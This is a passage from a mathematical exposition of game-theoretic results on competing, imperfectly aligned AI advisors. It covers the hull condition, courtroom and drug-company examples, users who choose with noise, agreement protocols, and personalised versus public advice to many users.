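4. By the hull condition, the mix in brackets is always within ε of u − c. The left side is therefore at least B − c − ε, and the right side is at most E₀(u) − c + ε.
5. The offset cancels, which leaves E₀(u) ≥ B − 2ε.

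The error counts twice because the mix may understate the user's utility after the switch and overstate it in the equilibrium. Step 3 depends on the identical induced distribution condition. Without it, E₁ would stand for something different in each advisor's inequality, and adding the inequalities would not give a meaningful result.

Suppose the user were getting less than B − 2ε. Switching to the aligned rule would then raise the weighted sum of the advisors' payoffs, which can happen only if at least one advisor's payoff rises. That advisor would want to switch, so the starting point wasn't an equilibrium.

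Collina and colleagues use a constant offset, but their proof also works if the offset depends on the state y. For example, a drug company might earn more in a bad flu season whatever the doctor prescribes. This adds a term c(y) to the company's utility, which could be large and unrelated to the doctor's interests. But advice doesn't change how often bad flu seasons occur, so the average of c(y) is the same in E₀ and E₁, and it cancels in step 5 just as *c* did. An advisor's utility therefore needs to resemble the user's only in the differences between actions within each state.

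The proof also needs less than a full equilibrium. It requires only that no advisor would gain by switching to the aligned rule, which may just mean telling the user everything. This makes the hardness results of Hossain and colleagues less worrying, since an advisor can compare its current rule with full disclosure without searching through every other rule. However, a company that only ever makes small adjustments might never try full disclosure. If the advisors overlook gains smaller than some amount *g*, each inequality in step 2 is off by at most *g*, and the user is guaranteed B − 2ε − g when the weights add up to 1. If the weights add up to 10, as they would for companies that give quality a weight of only 0.1, she could lose 10g instead of g.

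The same algebra shows that Hossain and colleagues' random games were unfavourable to the user. In the local equilibria they found, the advisors typically did better than under full disclosure. The advisors cannot all do better than under full disclosure when the hull condition holds exactly, because the weighted sum of their payoffs then increases with the user's payoff, which is highest under full disclosure. Hossain and colleagues drew every player's payoffs at random, so nothing tied the advisors' interests to the user's.

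### The courtroom with both lawyers

In the courtroom game, ε is 0 and the benchmark is 2, so the theorem predicts that the judge gets 2 in every equilibrium. These are the payoffs under three pairs of rules:

| What the lawyers do | Prosecutor | Defence | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say nothing | 5/3 | 0 | 5/3 |
| The prosecutor says nothing, and the defence reports half of the guilty as "innocent" | 2/3 | 1 | 5/3 |
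| Both disclose the truth | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |

If both lawyers are silent, the defence gains by switching to its half-and-half rule, but that leaves the prosecutor with 2/3. He can then get 4/3 by disclosing the truth, and the defence can't stop him.

If both disclose, neither can gain by changing its rule, because the judge would still learn the truth from the other. Disclosure is stable only if both do it. If only the prosecutor disclosed, he could go back to silence and get 5/3, and if only the defence did, it could go back to its half-and-half rule and get 1.

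We don't have to check every other possible rule, including those in which both lawyers are partly informative, because either lawyer can bring about the payoffs in the last row by disclosing alone. So in any equilibrium the prosecutor gets at least 4/3 and the defence at least 2/3. The judge's payoff is the sum of theirs, so she gets at least 2. She doesn't need to work out which lawyer is withholding information, because at least one of them always has a reason to disclose it.

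### Good and bad equilibria

The guarantee covers every equilibrium, so it has content only if at least one exists. One always does when there are two or more advisors and each can disclose everything the user needs, because full disclosure by two of them is stable, as it is in the courtroom. Collina and colleagues take this argument from Gentzkow and Kamenica. It makes full disclosure an equilibrium even when all the advisors have identical preferences and would much rather disclose nothing, which Gentzkow and Kamenica call "a seemingly unappealing prediction".

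They also observe that when one equilibrium is less informative than another, every advisor likes the less informative one at least as much. This is because, in their setting, any advisor could have added the missing information alone, and in equilibrium none wanted to. So it is risky to assume that advisors will settle on the equilibrium that is best for the user.

The courtroom with two identical defence lawyers and no prosecutor has this problem. Full disclosure gives each lawyer 2/3. If one uses the half-and-half rule and the other says nothing, which is also an equilibrium, each lawyer gets 1 and the judge gets 5/3, so the lawyers would presumably choose that. The hull condition fails here. Both lawyers, and so any mix of the two, get 0 from any conviction, while the judge gets 2 from a correct conviction and 1 from a wrong one. Any constant differs from at least one of the judge's two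 values by 1/2 or more, so ε is at least 1/2. The theorem therefore guarantees the judge no more than 2 − 1 = 1, which is less than the 5/3 she can get with no advice.

If a prosecutor joins the two defence lawyers, the condition holds again, with a weight of 1 on the prosecutor and one defence lawyer and 0 on the other defence lawyer. The half-and-half rule is then no longer an equilibrium. Adding advisors does not break the guarantee, whatever their interests, because they can be given zero weight. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a market in which each user picks one advisor. An additional advisor may still create a less informative equilibrium, but the user gets at least B − 2ε in every equilibrium.

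The doctor's case shows the same contrast between shared and separate biases. Suppose companies A and B make equally good drugs. Half of all patients need one of them, and their quality of treatment is 1 with either drug and 0 without. For the other half, the quality is 1 if the doctor prescribes nothing and 0.85 if she prescribes either drug. With no advice, she does best to prescribe for everyone, and the average quality is 0.925. The first-best is 1. Suppose also that the bonus is 0.2.

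If each model gets the bonus for any prescription, an unnecessary prescription is worth 0.85 + 0.2 = 1.05 to each model, and leaving the patient alone is worth only 1. Both models therefore do better if the doctor doesn't find out which patients don't need a drug. It is an equilibrium for both to stay silent, and the same would be true with a hundred such models.

Now suppose that each model gets the bonus only for its own company's drug, and that the uninformed doctor always prescribes A's. B's model gets 0.85 from an unnecessary prescription and 1 if the patient goes without, so it tells her who doesn't need the drug. The general bound for this case is 1 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.9, which is less than the doctor could get without advice, but the inequality in step 3 gives a better bound. The average of the two models' utilities is q plus 0.1 for any prescription, so in equilibrium the doctor can lose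 at most 0.1 of quality for each patient she treats beyond those who need it. An unnecessary prescription lowers quality by 0.15, so there can't be any, and she gets the first-best in every equilibrium.

Collina and colleagues note that, in the version of the game where the user picks one advisor, it is enough for the hull condition to hold for the combinations of action and state that can arise in equilibrium and for those that the aligned rule would produce, in one direction each. The same is true here, since steps 3 and 4 involve no other combinations. If the right treatment for an infection is always some drug, and the doctor knows this, the option of prescribing nothing adds no error.

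Users can still do well when the condition fails. If the prosecutor and the defence each get 1 for winning and 0 for losing, no mix of their payoffs depends on whether the defendant is guilty. The error is again at least 1/2, so the theorem guarantees the judge no more than it did with two defence lawyers. But Ravindran and Cui's theorem implies that she learns the truth in every equilibrium, because these lawyers are directly opposed. In Gradwohl and colleagues' example, both policy experts are nearly always biased towards adoption, so there is almost never a mix of their utilities close to the user's, but she still gets full information by choosing between them. Collina and colleagues' theorem and Gradwohl and colleagues' theorem each cover cases that the other doesn't, although Collina and colleagues call their own assumption "arguably more general".

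### Lawyers who ignore each other

The hull condition concerns only the advisors' interests. If a user's advisors meet it, could she get good advice just by consulting them all and combining what they tell her, even if they ignore one another?

Collina and colleagues prove that this isn't always enough, using the original courtroom game. Each lawyer now ignores the other and chooses the rule that would be best for him if he were the judge's only source of information. So the prosecutor says nothing useful, and the defence uses its half-and-half rule. The judge combines their messages correctly, but the prosecutor's adds nothing, so she gets 5/3 (the second row of the table above). This outcome isn't stable in the full game, because the prosecutor would notice what the defence was doing and disclose the truth.

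The lawyers' interests are the same in both versions and add up exactly to the judge's, so her extra 1/3 comes entirely from their reactions to each other. A company that trains its assistant as if its users consulted no other would be in the same position as the lawyers who don't react to each other. Asking five such assistants may still help, and in other games it might be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Collina and colleagues expect the benefits to grow as developers pay more attention to their rivals and as AI systems get better at strategic reasoning.

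### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that every advisor with a positive weight could make the same switch, so they must all have the same information and each must be able to pass it on alone. If the prosecutor in the courtroom game doesn't know whether the defendant is guilty, the payoffs still add up exactly, but he can no longer respond to the defence's half-and-half rule, and the judge's payoff returns to 5/3. The follow-up paper on personalization relaxes this assumption by comparing the user's payoff with what an aligned advisor could achieve using only the information the advisors have in common.

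The theorem also assumes that the user reasons correctly. In Step 1, she must be able to recognize a good conversation rule, use it well and ignore everything else. Gentzkow and Kamenica make a similar assumption, and explain that it prevents an advisor from drowning out its rivals with useless messages. If the defence could add ten thousand pages to the prosecutor's one-page report, and the judge couldn't tell which page mattered, the prosecutor might gain nothing by disclosing it. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their user has to form correct beliefs from everything she learns, and they see designing protocols that demand less of the participants as an important next step.

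The user doesn't have to know the weights, or even what each advisor wants. She responds only to the advisors' rules, and the weights appear only in the proof. This is an advantage over combining the models directly. An engineer who tried to build an aligned advisor for the doctor by averaging the companies' scores for each treatment would need the right weights and honest scores from the companies. Someone still has to estimate the weights to check whether the guarantee applies to a particular group of advisors, and Collina and colleagues leave open how to audit a real market for this.

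## Two variants: a user who errs, and a user who picks one advisor

The main theorem's most fragile assumption is the identical induced distribution condition, which requires the user to act the same way whichever advisor switches to the aligned rule. The condition can fail if she learns each action's value only approximately from that rule and two actions are almost equally good. A small detail from another advisor can then change which one she chooses.

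The choice between the two actions hardly affects the user's utility, but it may greatly affect the advisors'. Suppose two drug companies, A and B, each sell several drugs, and each patient's best drug from A is almost exactly as good as the best one from B. Each company's model gets a bonus of 0.2 when the doctor prescribes its company's drug. Suppose also that if either model alone switched to the aligned rule, the other's unchanged messages would tip the doctor towards the other company's drug, so the model that switched would collect no bonus. In equilibrium, one of the two models collects the bonus for each patient, an average of 0.1 per model. So both models may do better by withholding information that would raise the quality of treatment by almost 0.1, even though the average of their utilities matches the doctor's exactly and ε is 0.

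Collina and colleagues offer two ways around this problem. One changes how the user chooses her action, and the other changes which advisors she talks to.

### Choosing with some noise

In the first variant, the user follows two fixed rules. In every round she honestly reports her current estimate of each action's expected utility, and at the end she chooses by quantal response, a standard model of imperfect choice in behavioural economics. If μₐ is her estimate for action *a*, she chooses *a* with probability

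P(a) = exp(λμₐ) / Σ_b exp(λμ_b)

where the sum runs over all her actions. The parameter λ sets how sharply she responds to differences between them. If λ is 0, she picks at random, and as λ grows she comes closer to always taking the best action. Feng, Ho and Tang (2022), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, describe the same behaviour as adding random noise to the utility of each action and then taking the action with the highest total. The noise can represent mistakes, considerations that the model leaves out, or differences between people in a population.

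With two actions and λ = 13.9, she chooses as follows:

| How much better one action is | How often she takes it |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.3% |
| 0.1 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% |

A small change in her estimates now changes her behaviour only slightly. Collina and colleagues prove that if no estimate moves by more than η, no choice probability changes by more than a factor of e^(2λη).

The noise lowers her expected utility by at most log|A|/λ, where |A| is the number of actions and the logarithm is natural. The proof shows that the loss is at most the entropy of her choice (a measure of how random it is) divided by λ, and the entropy of a choice among |A| actions can't exceed log|A|. For two actions and λ = 13.9, this bound is 0.05. The actual loss is smaller, at most about 0.28/λ for two actions, or 0.02 here. She errs only when choosing an action, because she still forms her beliefs by Bayes'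 rule.

Collina and colleagues suggest that a fully rational user might also commit to these rules to get better information. Noise can get a user better information even with one advisor. Feng and colleagues prove that when a user has two possible actions and the advisor's payoff depends only on which one she takes, the advisor's best strategy reveals less to a more rational user.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, who gains equally from any conviction, is an example. Facing a perfectly rational judge, he incriminates three in seven innocent defendants, and she reaches the right verdict 70% of the time. If she uses quantal response with λ = 13.9, she convicts only half the time when guilt and innocence are equally likely, so he needs stronger evidence. His best rule then incriminates about two in seven innocent defendants, and she is right about 79% of the time, despite her errors. The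 effect shrinks as she errs less. Chen and Lin (2023), in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, show that, under natural assumptions, the most a lone advisor can achieve changes little if the user only approximately best-responds.

### An approximate version of the proof

With several advisors, the noise makes it possible to replace the identical induced distribution condition with an approximate one. Choose a reference rule, such as honest reporting, and let δ be the most by which the distribution of actions and states can depend on which advisor switches to it. Utilities run from 0 to 1, so replacing one advisor's switch with another's changes any advisor's expected payoff by at most δ. The earlier proof then goes through with δ as an extra error, and the user's utility in every equilibrium is at least

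R − 2ε − δ

where R is what she would get from a single advisor using the reference rule. If the weights in the hull condition add up to 10 instead of 1, δ counts ten times.

Suppose the reference rule always brings her estimates within η of the values she would calculate from everyone's evidence. Then her estimates after one advisor switches are within 2η of her estimates after another switches, so δ is at most e^(4λη) − 1.

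One step of this proof needs more than Collina and colleagues state. They say that "by definition" the user gets R after an advisor switches to the reference rule. But R is her utility when she talks to that advisor alone, and the other advisors are still talking after the switch. This did no harm in the main theorem because she could ignore them. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) describes the general principle that a more informative experiment never lowers the payoff of a Bayesian who maximizes expected utility, whatever decision she faces. A user who chooses by quantal response doesn't maximize expected utility, and under her fixed rules she can't ignore any advisor.

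Extra information can therefore hurt her. Suppose she knows only that one of two actions is better by 0.3 on average. With λ = 13.9, she takes the worse one 1.5% of the time, for an average loss of about 0.005. Another advisor then tells her whether the difference is 0.1 or 0.5, which are equally likely. The same action is best either way, so this information would make no difference to a user who never errs. But she now takes the worse action 20% of the time when the difference is 0.1, and her average loss doubles to about 0.010.

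This step of the proof needs only an inequality. If the other advisors' messages only add to what the user learns from the one that switched, they can't lower the utility she could get by choosing perfectly, and her noise lowers her utility by at most log|A|/λ. The guarantee then holds with one more log|A|/λ subtracted. Nothing more needs to be subtracted if her estimates remain accurate while all the advisors are talking, because accurate estimates bring her close to the first-best. But this accuracy is an extra assumption, because the results that Collina and colleagues use to establish it concern a conversation between two parties, whereas here her reports to one advisor also reflect what the others have told her.

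### When agreement means accuracy

The reference rule in the final result is honest reporting, which the user also follows. In each round, the advisor states its current estimate of the user's expected utility from each action, and she replies with her own. Could they learn what they need from each other this way, without ever describing their evidence?

They can at least reach agreement. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two honest Bayesians with the same prior can't hold different opinions once each opinion is common knowledge between them. Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, showed that if they repeatedly announce their estimates of a number between 0 and 1, they need on the order of 1/(ρζ²) messages to come within ζ of each other with probability 1 − ρ, however much each of them knows. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, extended this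 to *d* numbers at once, for which 3d/(ζ²ρ) messages are enough. The user's conversation covers one number for each action, so *d* is |A|.

Aaronson also faced a version of the tipping problem. People with limited computing power can only approximate their Bayesian estimates, so they may send the wrong message when an estimate is near the boundary between two possible messages. He solved this by adding random noise to the messages, much as quantal response adds it to the user's choice. His procedure still takes time exponential in 1/ζ⁶, and he calls it impractical. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* avoids perfect Bayesian reasoning by requiring only that, over many cases, each party's estimates are right on average, given its current estimate and the other's last one. But the equilibrium result for the noisy user still assumes Bayesian beliefs.

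Agreement does not guarantee accuracy. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives an example in which two people each see a random bit and want to know whether the bits differ. Similarly, suppose a patient needs one drug if two test results match and another if they don't. The doctor has one result and her advisor has the other. Neither result alone indicates which drug is right, so the doctor and advisor each report a probability of one half and never change it. They agree, but she prescribes the right drug only half the time, whereas she would have been right every time if they had shared their test results.

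Such pieces of evidence are complements, because each is worth more to someone who has the other. Pieces of evidence are substitutes when each is worth less to someone who already has the other. Suppose instead that the doctor and the advisor each have the result of a separate test for the same disease, which is present half the time. Each test is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. With no test, the expected squared error in the estimated probability of disease is 0.25. The first result reduces it by 0.09 and the second by only about 0.04.

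Frongillo and colleagues require this pattern of diminishing returns to hold both for the original evidence and after either party has narrowed down what the other might have seen. They prove that parties who agree closely under this condition are also close to the estimate they would reach by pooling their evidence. If the condition fails by a small amount, the limit on their expected squared error rises by the same amount. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) uses a weaker condition, which requires that whenever the combined evidence predicts better than a constant guess, at least one party's evidence also does so on its own, by an amount that depends on the combined improvement. The two matching test results fail this condition too, since neither is useful alone.

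For the user's game, Collina and colleagues apply the substitutes condition to the utility of every action. They take Frongillo and colleagues' theorem to mean that once the two parties' estimates are within ζ of each other, each of the user's estimates is within 10ζ^(1/3) of the correct value. The original theorem is weaker, because it limits only the squared error averaged over all cases, which still allows large errors in rare cases. It does imply that the errors are small in most cases, but the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy would have to be recalculated.

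### How many rounds does the guarantee need?

The result as Collina and colleagues state it combines all these errors. After K rounds of conversation, under the substitutes condition and the hull condition, the user's utility in every equilibrium is at least

OPT − 2ε − [2(10ζ^(1/3) + ρ) + e^(40λζ^(1/3)) − 1 + ρ] − log|A|/λ

where ρ is the chance that the conversation fails to reach agreement and ζ = √(3|A|/(Kρ)). The terms pull against each other. A larger λ reduces the cost of noise but makes the user more sensitive to errors in her estimates, so these must be smaller.

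Suppose the user has two actions and allows 0.05 for the loss from noise, 0.05 for the exponential term minus 1, and 0.01 for ρ.

1. The cost of noise is log 2/λ. Setting this to 0.05 gives λ = 0.693/0.05 ≈ 13.9.
2. The exponential term requires 40λζ^(1/3) = log 1.05 ≈ 0.0488. So ζ^(1/3) ≈ 0.0488/554.5 ≈ 8.8 × 10⁻⁵.
3. Cubing gives ζ ≈ 6.8 × 10⁻¹³.
4. The number of rounds is K = 3 × 2/(ζ² × 0.01) = 600/(4.6 × 10⁻²⁵) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷.

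At a million rounds a second, this would take about 3,000 times the age of the universe. If the alignment error accounts for another 0.05 of loss (so ε = 0.025), the final guarantee is OPT − 0.18, because ρ is subtracted three times and the estimation error adds a little more loss. Even with the first two allowances raised to 0.2 each, the process would need about 10²⁰ rounds. Halving them from 0.05 to 0.025 would multiply the original number of rounds by nearly 4,000.

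The result shows that exchanging honest estimates can in principle be enough, but the number of rounds it guarantees to be sufficient is too large to be useful in practice. Real conversations might need far fewer. The number is huge mainly because ζ has to be so small, since the bound on accuracy depends on the cube root of ζ and K grows with 1/ζ². Other ways of communicating can be much faster. Frongillo and colleagues show that, under the substitutes condition, a different protocol reaches agreement and accuracy with a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. Exchanging only preferred actions is also faster, taking about 3/(2ζρ) messages in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, whatever the number of possible outcomes. But the parties then agree only on which actions are nearly best, and the stability argument needs accurate values for all actions.

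### Picking one advisor

The second variant, the selection game, doesn't depend on any of this. The advisors fix their conversation rules as before. The user then works out the expected utility she would get from consulting each advisor alone, picks the one that offers the most, and uses only that advisor in every case. She is again a perfect reasoner who takes the best action. Collina and colleagues suggest that she might be an employee whose company signs a contract with one AI provider after a trial period.

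If the hull condition holds with error ε, the user is guaranteed at least B − 2ε in every Nash equilibrium, where B is the aligned-advisor benchmark. This guarantee doesn't require substitutes, long messages or an aligned rule that can teach her the best action. The proof starts by supposing that she gets less than B − 2ε in some equilibrium.

1. An advisor that switched to the aligned rule would offer her B, which is more than her best current offer, so she would pick it.
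2. She would then talk to nobody else. The outcome would depend only on the aligned rule, so it would be the same whichever advisor had switched.
3. The rest of the proof is the same as for the main theorem. No advisor gains by switching, so the hull condition implies that she is already getting at least B − 2ε, which contradicts the starting assumption.

In the original game, only the second step needed a special condition, because the other advisors' messages could still affect the user's choice, but here she can't hear them.

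For example, suppose the judge in the original courtroom game picks the defence, who reports 15% of guilty defendants as "innocent" and the rest truthfully. The judge gets 1.9 and the prosecutor gets 1.13. If the prosecutor then offers to report just under 30% of innocent defendants as "guilty" and the rest truthfully, the judge picks him because she gets slightly more than 1.9, and his payoff rises to 1.43. The defence now gets 0.47, but could get about 0.77 by winning her back with a slightly better offer. The lawyer she passes over always has a reason to outbid the other until she gets the benchmark of 2. The gain from outbidding shrinks, though, from 0.3 when she is getting 1.9 to 0.03 when she is getting 1.99.

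### A weaker condition on the advisors' interests

This proof needs only a weaker form of the hull condition. The weighted mix of the advisors' utilities must be at most ε above the user's utility minus the constant for action-state pairs that can arise in equilibrium, and at most ε below that difference for pairs that the aligned rule would produce.

Suppose all the advisors fear lawsuits and so value a dangerous prescription 0.4 less than the doctor does, but their average utility otherwise matches hers. The full hull condition can't hold for this average with ε below 0.2, because the best constant can only split the difference. Under the weaker condition, ε can be 0. The mix falls short of the doctor's utility only for the dangerous prescription, which the aligned rule never leads to, and falling short is harmless in equilibrium. A shared liking for unnecessary prescriptions would still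 matter, because the mix would then exceed the doctor's utility for something that might happen in equilibrium. The weaker condition is harder to check, though. Knowing everyone's preferences is enough to check the full condition, but taking full advantage of the weaker one also requires finding out what can happen in equilibrium.

### The price of choosing only one

A user who picks one advisor can't combine what several advisors could tell her, so she can't get more than B, however hard they compete. Suppose a doctor's patient has one of 16 equally likely conditions, each with its own treatment, and each advisor can send her a single yes or no. With one answer, even from an aligned advisor, she finds the right treatment only one time in eight. Five advisors who coordinated their answers could identify the condition every time. The selection game guarantees her a chance close to 1/8, which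 is near the benchmark but still low.

She must also evaluate each advisor correctly, which means knowing how much she would gain on average from its rule if she used it as well as possible. The proof still works if she makes small mistakes. If her evaluation of each advisor is off by at most *m*, then whenever she is getting less than B − 2m, she will still pick any advisor that switches to the aligned rule. Her guarantee therefore becomes B − 2ε or B − 2m, whichever is lower. About 1,060 independent test cases per advisor would be enough to evaluate five advisors to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, by the same statistical inequality that Collina and colleagues use for random errors in alignment. A large company could run that many, provided that it can find out how well each test case turned out and that the advisors behave the same way after the trial.

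Finally, as in the original game, an advisor gains nothing from being preferred to its rivals. This partly fits the drug companies, because a company profits from a prescription whichever model recommended it. But a real AI provider also earns fees from its customers. Suppose each advisor receives an extra payoff *s* if the user picks it. An advisor she has passed over then has one more reason to switch to the aligned rule, and the inequalities in the third step become stricter. If the advisor she picks has weight *w*, her guarantee rises to B − 2ε + s(1 − w) or B, whichever is lower. If an advisor loses on balance by serving her, *s* is negative and the guarantee falls.

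Advisors' desire for customers therefore helps the user as long as she can tell which advisor serves her best. If she can't, the same fees reward an advisor for doing well in her trial, however it does so, and *m* may grow.

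## Many users, and advisors who know different things

A company that offers an AI advisor usually serves many users, who may want different things. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina and colleagues extend the selection game to many users and ask whether competition can serve all of them at once. The answer depends on whether advisors can treat users differently.

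In the personalised game, each advisor fixes a separate conversation rule for each user, and a user sees only the rules meant for her. A chatbot that remembers its account holders fits this game. In the public game, which Collina and colleagues call anonymous, each advisor fixes one rule for everybody, and everybody can see it. An open-weight model fits this game, as does a model that people can use without identifying themselves. In both games, each user picks the advisor that serves her best, and an advisor's utility can depend on what all the users do.

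### Splitting an advisor's interests by user

The hull condition has to change, because an advisor's utility now covers many people's actions. From here on, *i* labels a user and *j* an advisor. Weak market alignment has two parts:

- Each advisor's utility is, up to a constant and an error of at most ε_P, a sum of separate parts, one for each user: λⱼ₁Fⱼ₁(a₁, y) + … + λⱼₙFⱼₙ(aₙ, y). The part Fⱼᵢ depends only on user *i*'s action and the state, and the weight λⱼᵢ, which can't be negative, is how much the advisor cares about it.
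- Each user's utility is, up to a constant and an error of at most ε_U, a non-negative weighted mix of the advisors' parts for her: w₁ᵢF₁ᵢ(aᵢ, y) + … + wₖᵢFₖᵢ(aᵢ, y). An advisor with a positive weight in her mix must also give her part a positive weight in its own utility.

The second part applies the single-user condition to each user in turn. The drug companies meet it if each company's payoff is the sum, over all doctors, of the quality of treatment plus a bonus for its own drug. For each doctor, the bonuses cancel as they did before.

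The first part rules out interests that depend on combinations of users' actions. A campaign that wants as many votes as possible satisfies it exactly, because each vote adds the same amount. If the campaign cares only about winning, it fails the condition, because one more vote matters only when the others are nearly tied. With many voters, any formula that adds up a separate value for each person's vote will, for some pattern of votes, be off by almost half the difference in value between losing and winning.

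Suppose for now that all advisors have the same information, and let Bᵢ be user *i*'s aligned-advisor benchmark. Collina and colleagues prove that in every Nash equilibrium of the personalised game, user *i* gets at least

Bᵢ − 2ε_U − 2ε_P(w₁ᵢ/λ₁ᵢ + … + wₖᵢ/λₖᵢ)

where the sum in brackets leaves out advisors with no weight in her mix. With no errors, the proof runs as follows.

1. Suppose user *i* gets less than Bᵢ in some equilibrium. An advisor could switch the rule it shows her to her aligned rule and leave its other rules alone. She would pick that advisor and get Bᵢ.
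2. The other users don't see the switch, so they act as before. Their parts of the advisor's utility stay the same and cancel from the comparison.
3. No advisor gains by switching, so no advisor's part for user *i* can rise.
4. Her utility is a weighted mix of those parts, so it can't rise either. But step 1 says that it does.

The errors enter the bound much as they did with one user, except that ε_P is divided by the advisor's weight on the user. The resulting loss could be large in a market with many users. If an advisor's utility runs from 0 to 1 and it cares equally about 1,000 users, it gives each a weight of 1/1,000. If the weights in a user's mix add up to 1, an ε_P of 0.0001 lowers her guarantee by 0.2. An advisor may neglect her if her part of its utility is smaller than its interest in some combination of other people's choices.

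### How a public rule can silence everyone

The second step of this proof fails in the public game because other users also see the new rule and may act differently. Collina and colleagues give an example in which this leaves every user with almost nothing, even though weak market alignment holds exactly.

The state is one of 11 equally likely values. Both advisors know which one, but the two users don't. Each user can name a value or take a safe action. A user gets 1 for naming the right value, 0 for a wrong one and 0.1 for the safe action. A blind guess earns 1/11 on average, or about 0.09, so without advice each user takes the safe action.

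Each advisor wants one user informed and, more strongly, wants the other to play safe. Advisor 1 gets 1/3 if user 1 names the right value and 2/3 if user 2 plays safe. Advisor 2 gets 1/3 if user 2 names the right value and 2/3 if user 1 plays safe. User 1's utility is the part of Advisor 1's payoff that depends on her action, plus 0.1 times the part of Advisor 2's payoff that depends on it. User 2's utility is defined the same way, with the advisors reversed.

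If both advisors say nothing, both users take the safe action, and each advisor gets 2/3. An advisor that disclosed the state would get only 1/3, because both users would hear it. Partial disclosure doesn't help either, because the users have the same preferences and evidence and so react to any public rule in the same way. If they abandon the safe action with probability *p*, an advisor gets at most *p*/3 + 2(1 − *p*)/3, which is 2/3 − *p*/3. Silence is therefore an equilibrium, and each user gets 0.1 instead of 1.

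Silence isn't the only equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for both advisors to disclose the state, because neither can undo the disclosure alone. But both advisors prefer silence, and Collina and colleagues' theorem for the personalised game covers every equilibrium.

Now the advisors can tell each user something different. If both advisors start out silent, Advisor 1 can raise its payoff to 1 by telling user 1 the state and still saying nothing to user 2. Advisor 2 then gets a payoff of 0 and does better by telling user 2 the state.

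| What the advisors do | Advisor 1 | Advisor 2 | User 1 | User 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say nothing | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Advisor 1 tells user 1 only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Advisor 1 tells user 1, and Advisor 2 tells user 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

The advisors are in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, each gains by informing its own user, but both end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. Collina and colleagues compare this to a 1988 result by the economists Thisse and Vives, in which firms that can charge each customer a different price drive one another's prices down to cost.

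### When public rules are enough

The public game can go wrong because an advisor may want a particular user to stay uninformed. Strong market alignment rules this out. It requires each relevant advisor's utility to be, up to a constant and an error of at most ε, a non-negative weighted sum of the users' utilities. Every user must have a positive weight with at least one of these advisors. A patients' association that puts its members first but wishes nobody harm would qualify. The advisors in the 11-value example miss the condition by at least 1/3, because each loses 2/3 when one user gives up the safe action for the right answer.

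Under strong market alignment, public rules are enough if each relevant advisor has a rule that is best for all users at once. Full disclosure is such a rule whenever messages are long enough. User *i* then gets at least Bᵢ − 2ε/λᵢ in every equilibrium, where λᵢ is the largest weight that any relevant advisor gives her. If she got less, the advisor that gives her this weight could switch to full disclosure. She would gain and no other user would lose, so the advisor would gain too.

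If messages are too short for that, the best rule for one user may not be the best for another. An advisor can spend the first round asking the user who she is, then follow the rule that is best for her in the remaining rounds. She has no reason to lie, because no other user's rule would serve her better. The guarantee falls because she loses a round, and because the advisor weighs her gain against the other users' loss of a round. If an advisor values 100 users equally and the last round is worth at most 0.001 to each, the second effect lowers the guarantee by up to 0.099.

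Asking users for their names wouldn't end the silence in the 11-value example, because Advisor 1 knows that user 2 would claim to be user 1. The personalised game works there only because users can't impersonate one another.

Strong market alignment is much more demanding than the weak version, and Collina and colleagues also found it harder to meet in tests on survey data. The drug companies don't meet it. If a company gets a bonus *b* when a doctor chooses its drug over an equally good one, ε is at least *b*/2, since both drugs give every doctor the same utility. With *n* doctors whom each company values equally, the guarantee allows a loss of *nb*. For a bonus of 0.2 and ten doctors, the allowed loss is 2, which is more than anyone could lose on a scale from 0 to 1.

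But the condition isn't necessary. If the ten doctors have the same preferences and the same evidence, they all respond to a public rule the same way. Each company then faces the same choice as if it were advising one doctor, so the single-user guarantee applies. The two users in the 11-value example were also alike, but the advisors wanted different things from them.

### When a new user arrives

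The set of users changes over time, and a new user may not meet the conditions. Collina and colleagues model her arrival by letting each advisor put some weight on its old utility and the rest on any function of the new user's action and the state.

In the personalised game, the original users keep the same guarantee as before. When an advisor improves its rule for one of them, the newcomer's behaviour doesn't change, so her part cancels out of the comparison like everyone else's. The newcomer has no guarantee unless the advisors' parts for her also fit her utility.

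In the public game, adding one user can ruin the outcome for the others. Suppose there is one advisor, one user and two equally likely states. The user gets 1 for naming the state correctly and 2/3 for playing safe, which is better than the 1/2 she can expect from guessing. The advisor's utility is half of hers, so it tells her the state, and she gets 1. Then a second user with the same preferences arrives, and half of the advisor's utility now depends on the second user playing safe.

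| What the advisor does | Advisor | Original user | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells everyone | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Tells nobody | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Tells only the original user | 3/4 | 1 | 2/3 |

With a public rule, the advisor can't choose the last row, so it tells nobody. Adding advisors with the same interests doesn't necessarily help, because none of them would gain by speaking up. A drug company might be in a similar position if it wanted doctors to know about a side effect but not the lawyers who could sue over it.

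### What the advisors know in common

The proof for the personalised game, like the one for the single-user game, requires the relevant advisors to have the same information. When they don't, Collina and colleagues lower the benchmark by limiting the aligned advisor to information that every relevant advisor has.

Suppose the state consists of three independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the user scores 1/3 for each bit she guesses correctly. Advisor A knows the first two bits and Advisor B knows the last two, so the middle bit is the only one they both know.

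| What the user learns | Her expected score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 |
| The middle bit, which A and B both know | 2/3 |
| Everything A knows | 5/6 |
| All three bits | 1 |

The benchmark is 2/3, although an aligned advisor with A's knowledge could get her 5/6. If a mix of the advisors' utilities matches hers only when it includes a third advisor, who knows the first and last bits, the three advisors have no knowledge in common and the benchmark falls to 1/2. The guarantee holds for any group of advisors that meets the condition, whatever the other advisors do. A larger group may match her interests better but have less knowledge in common.

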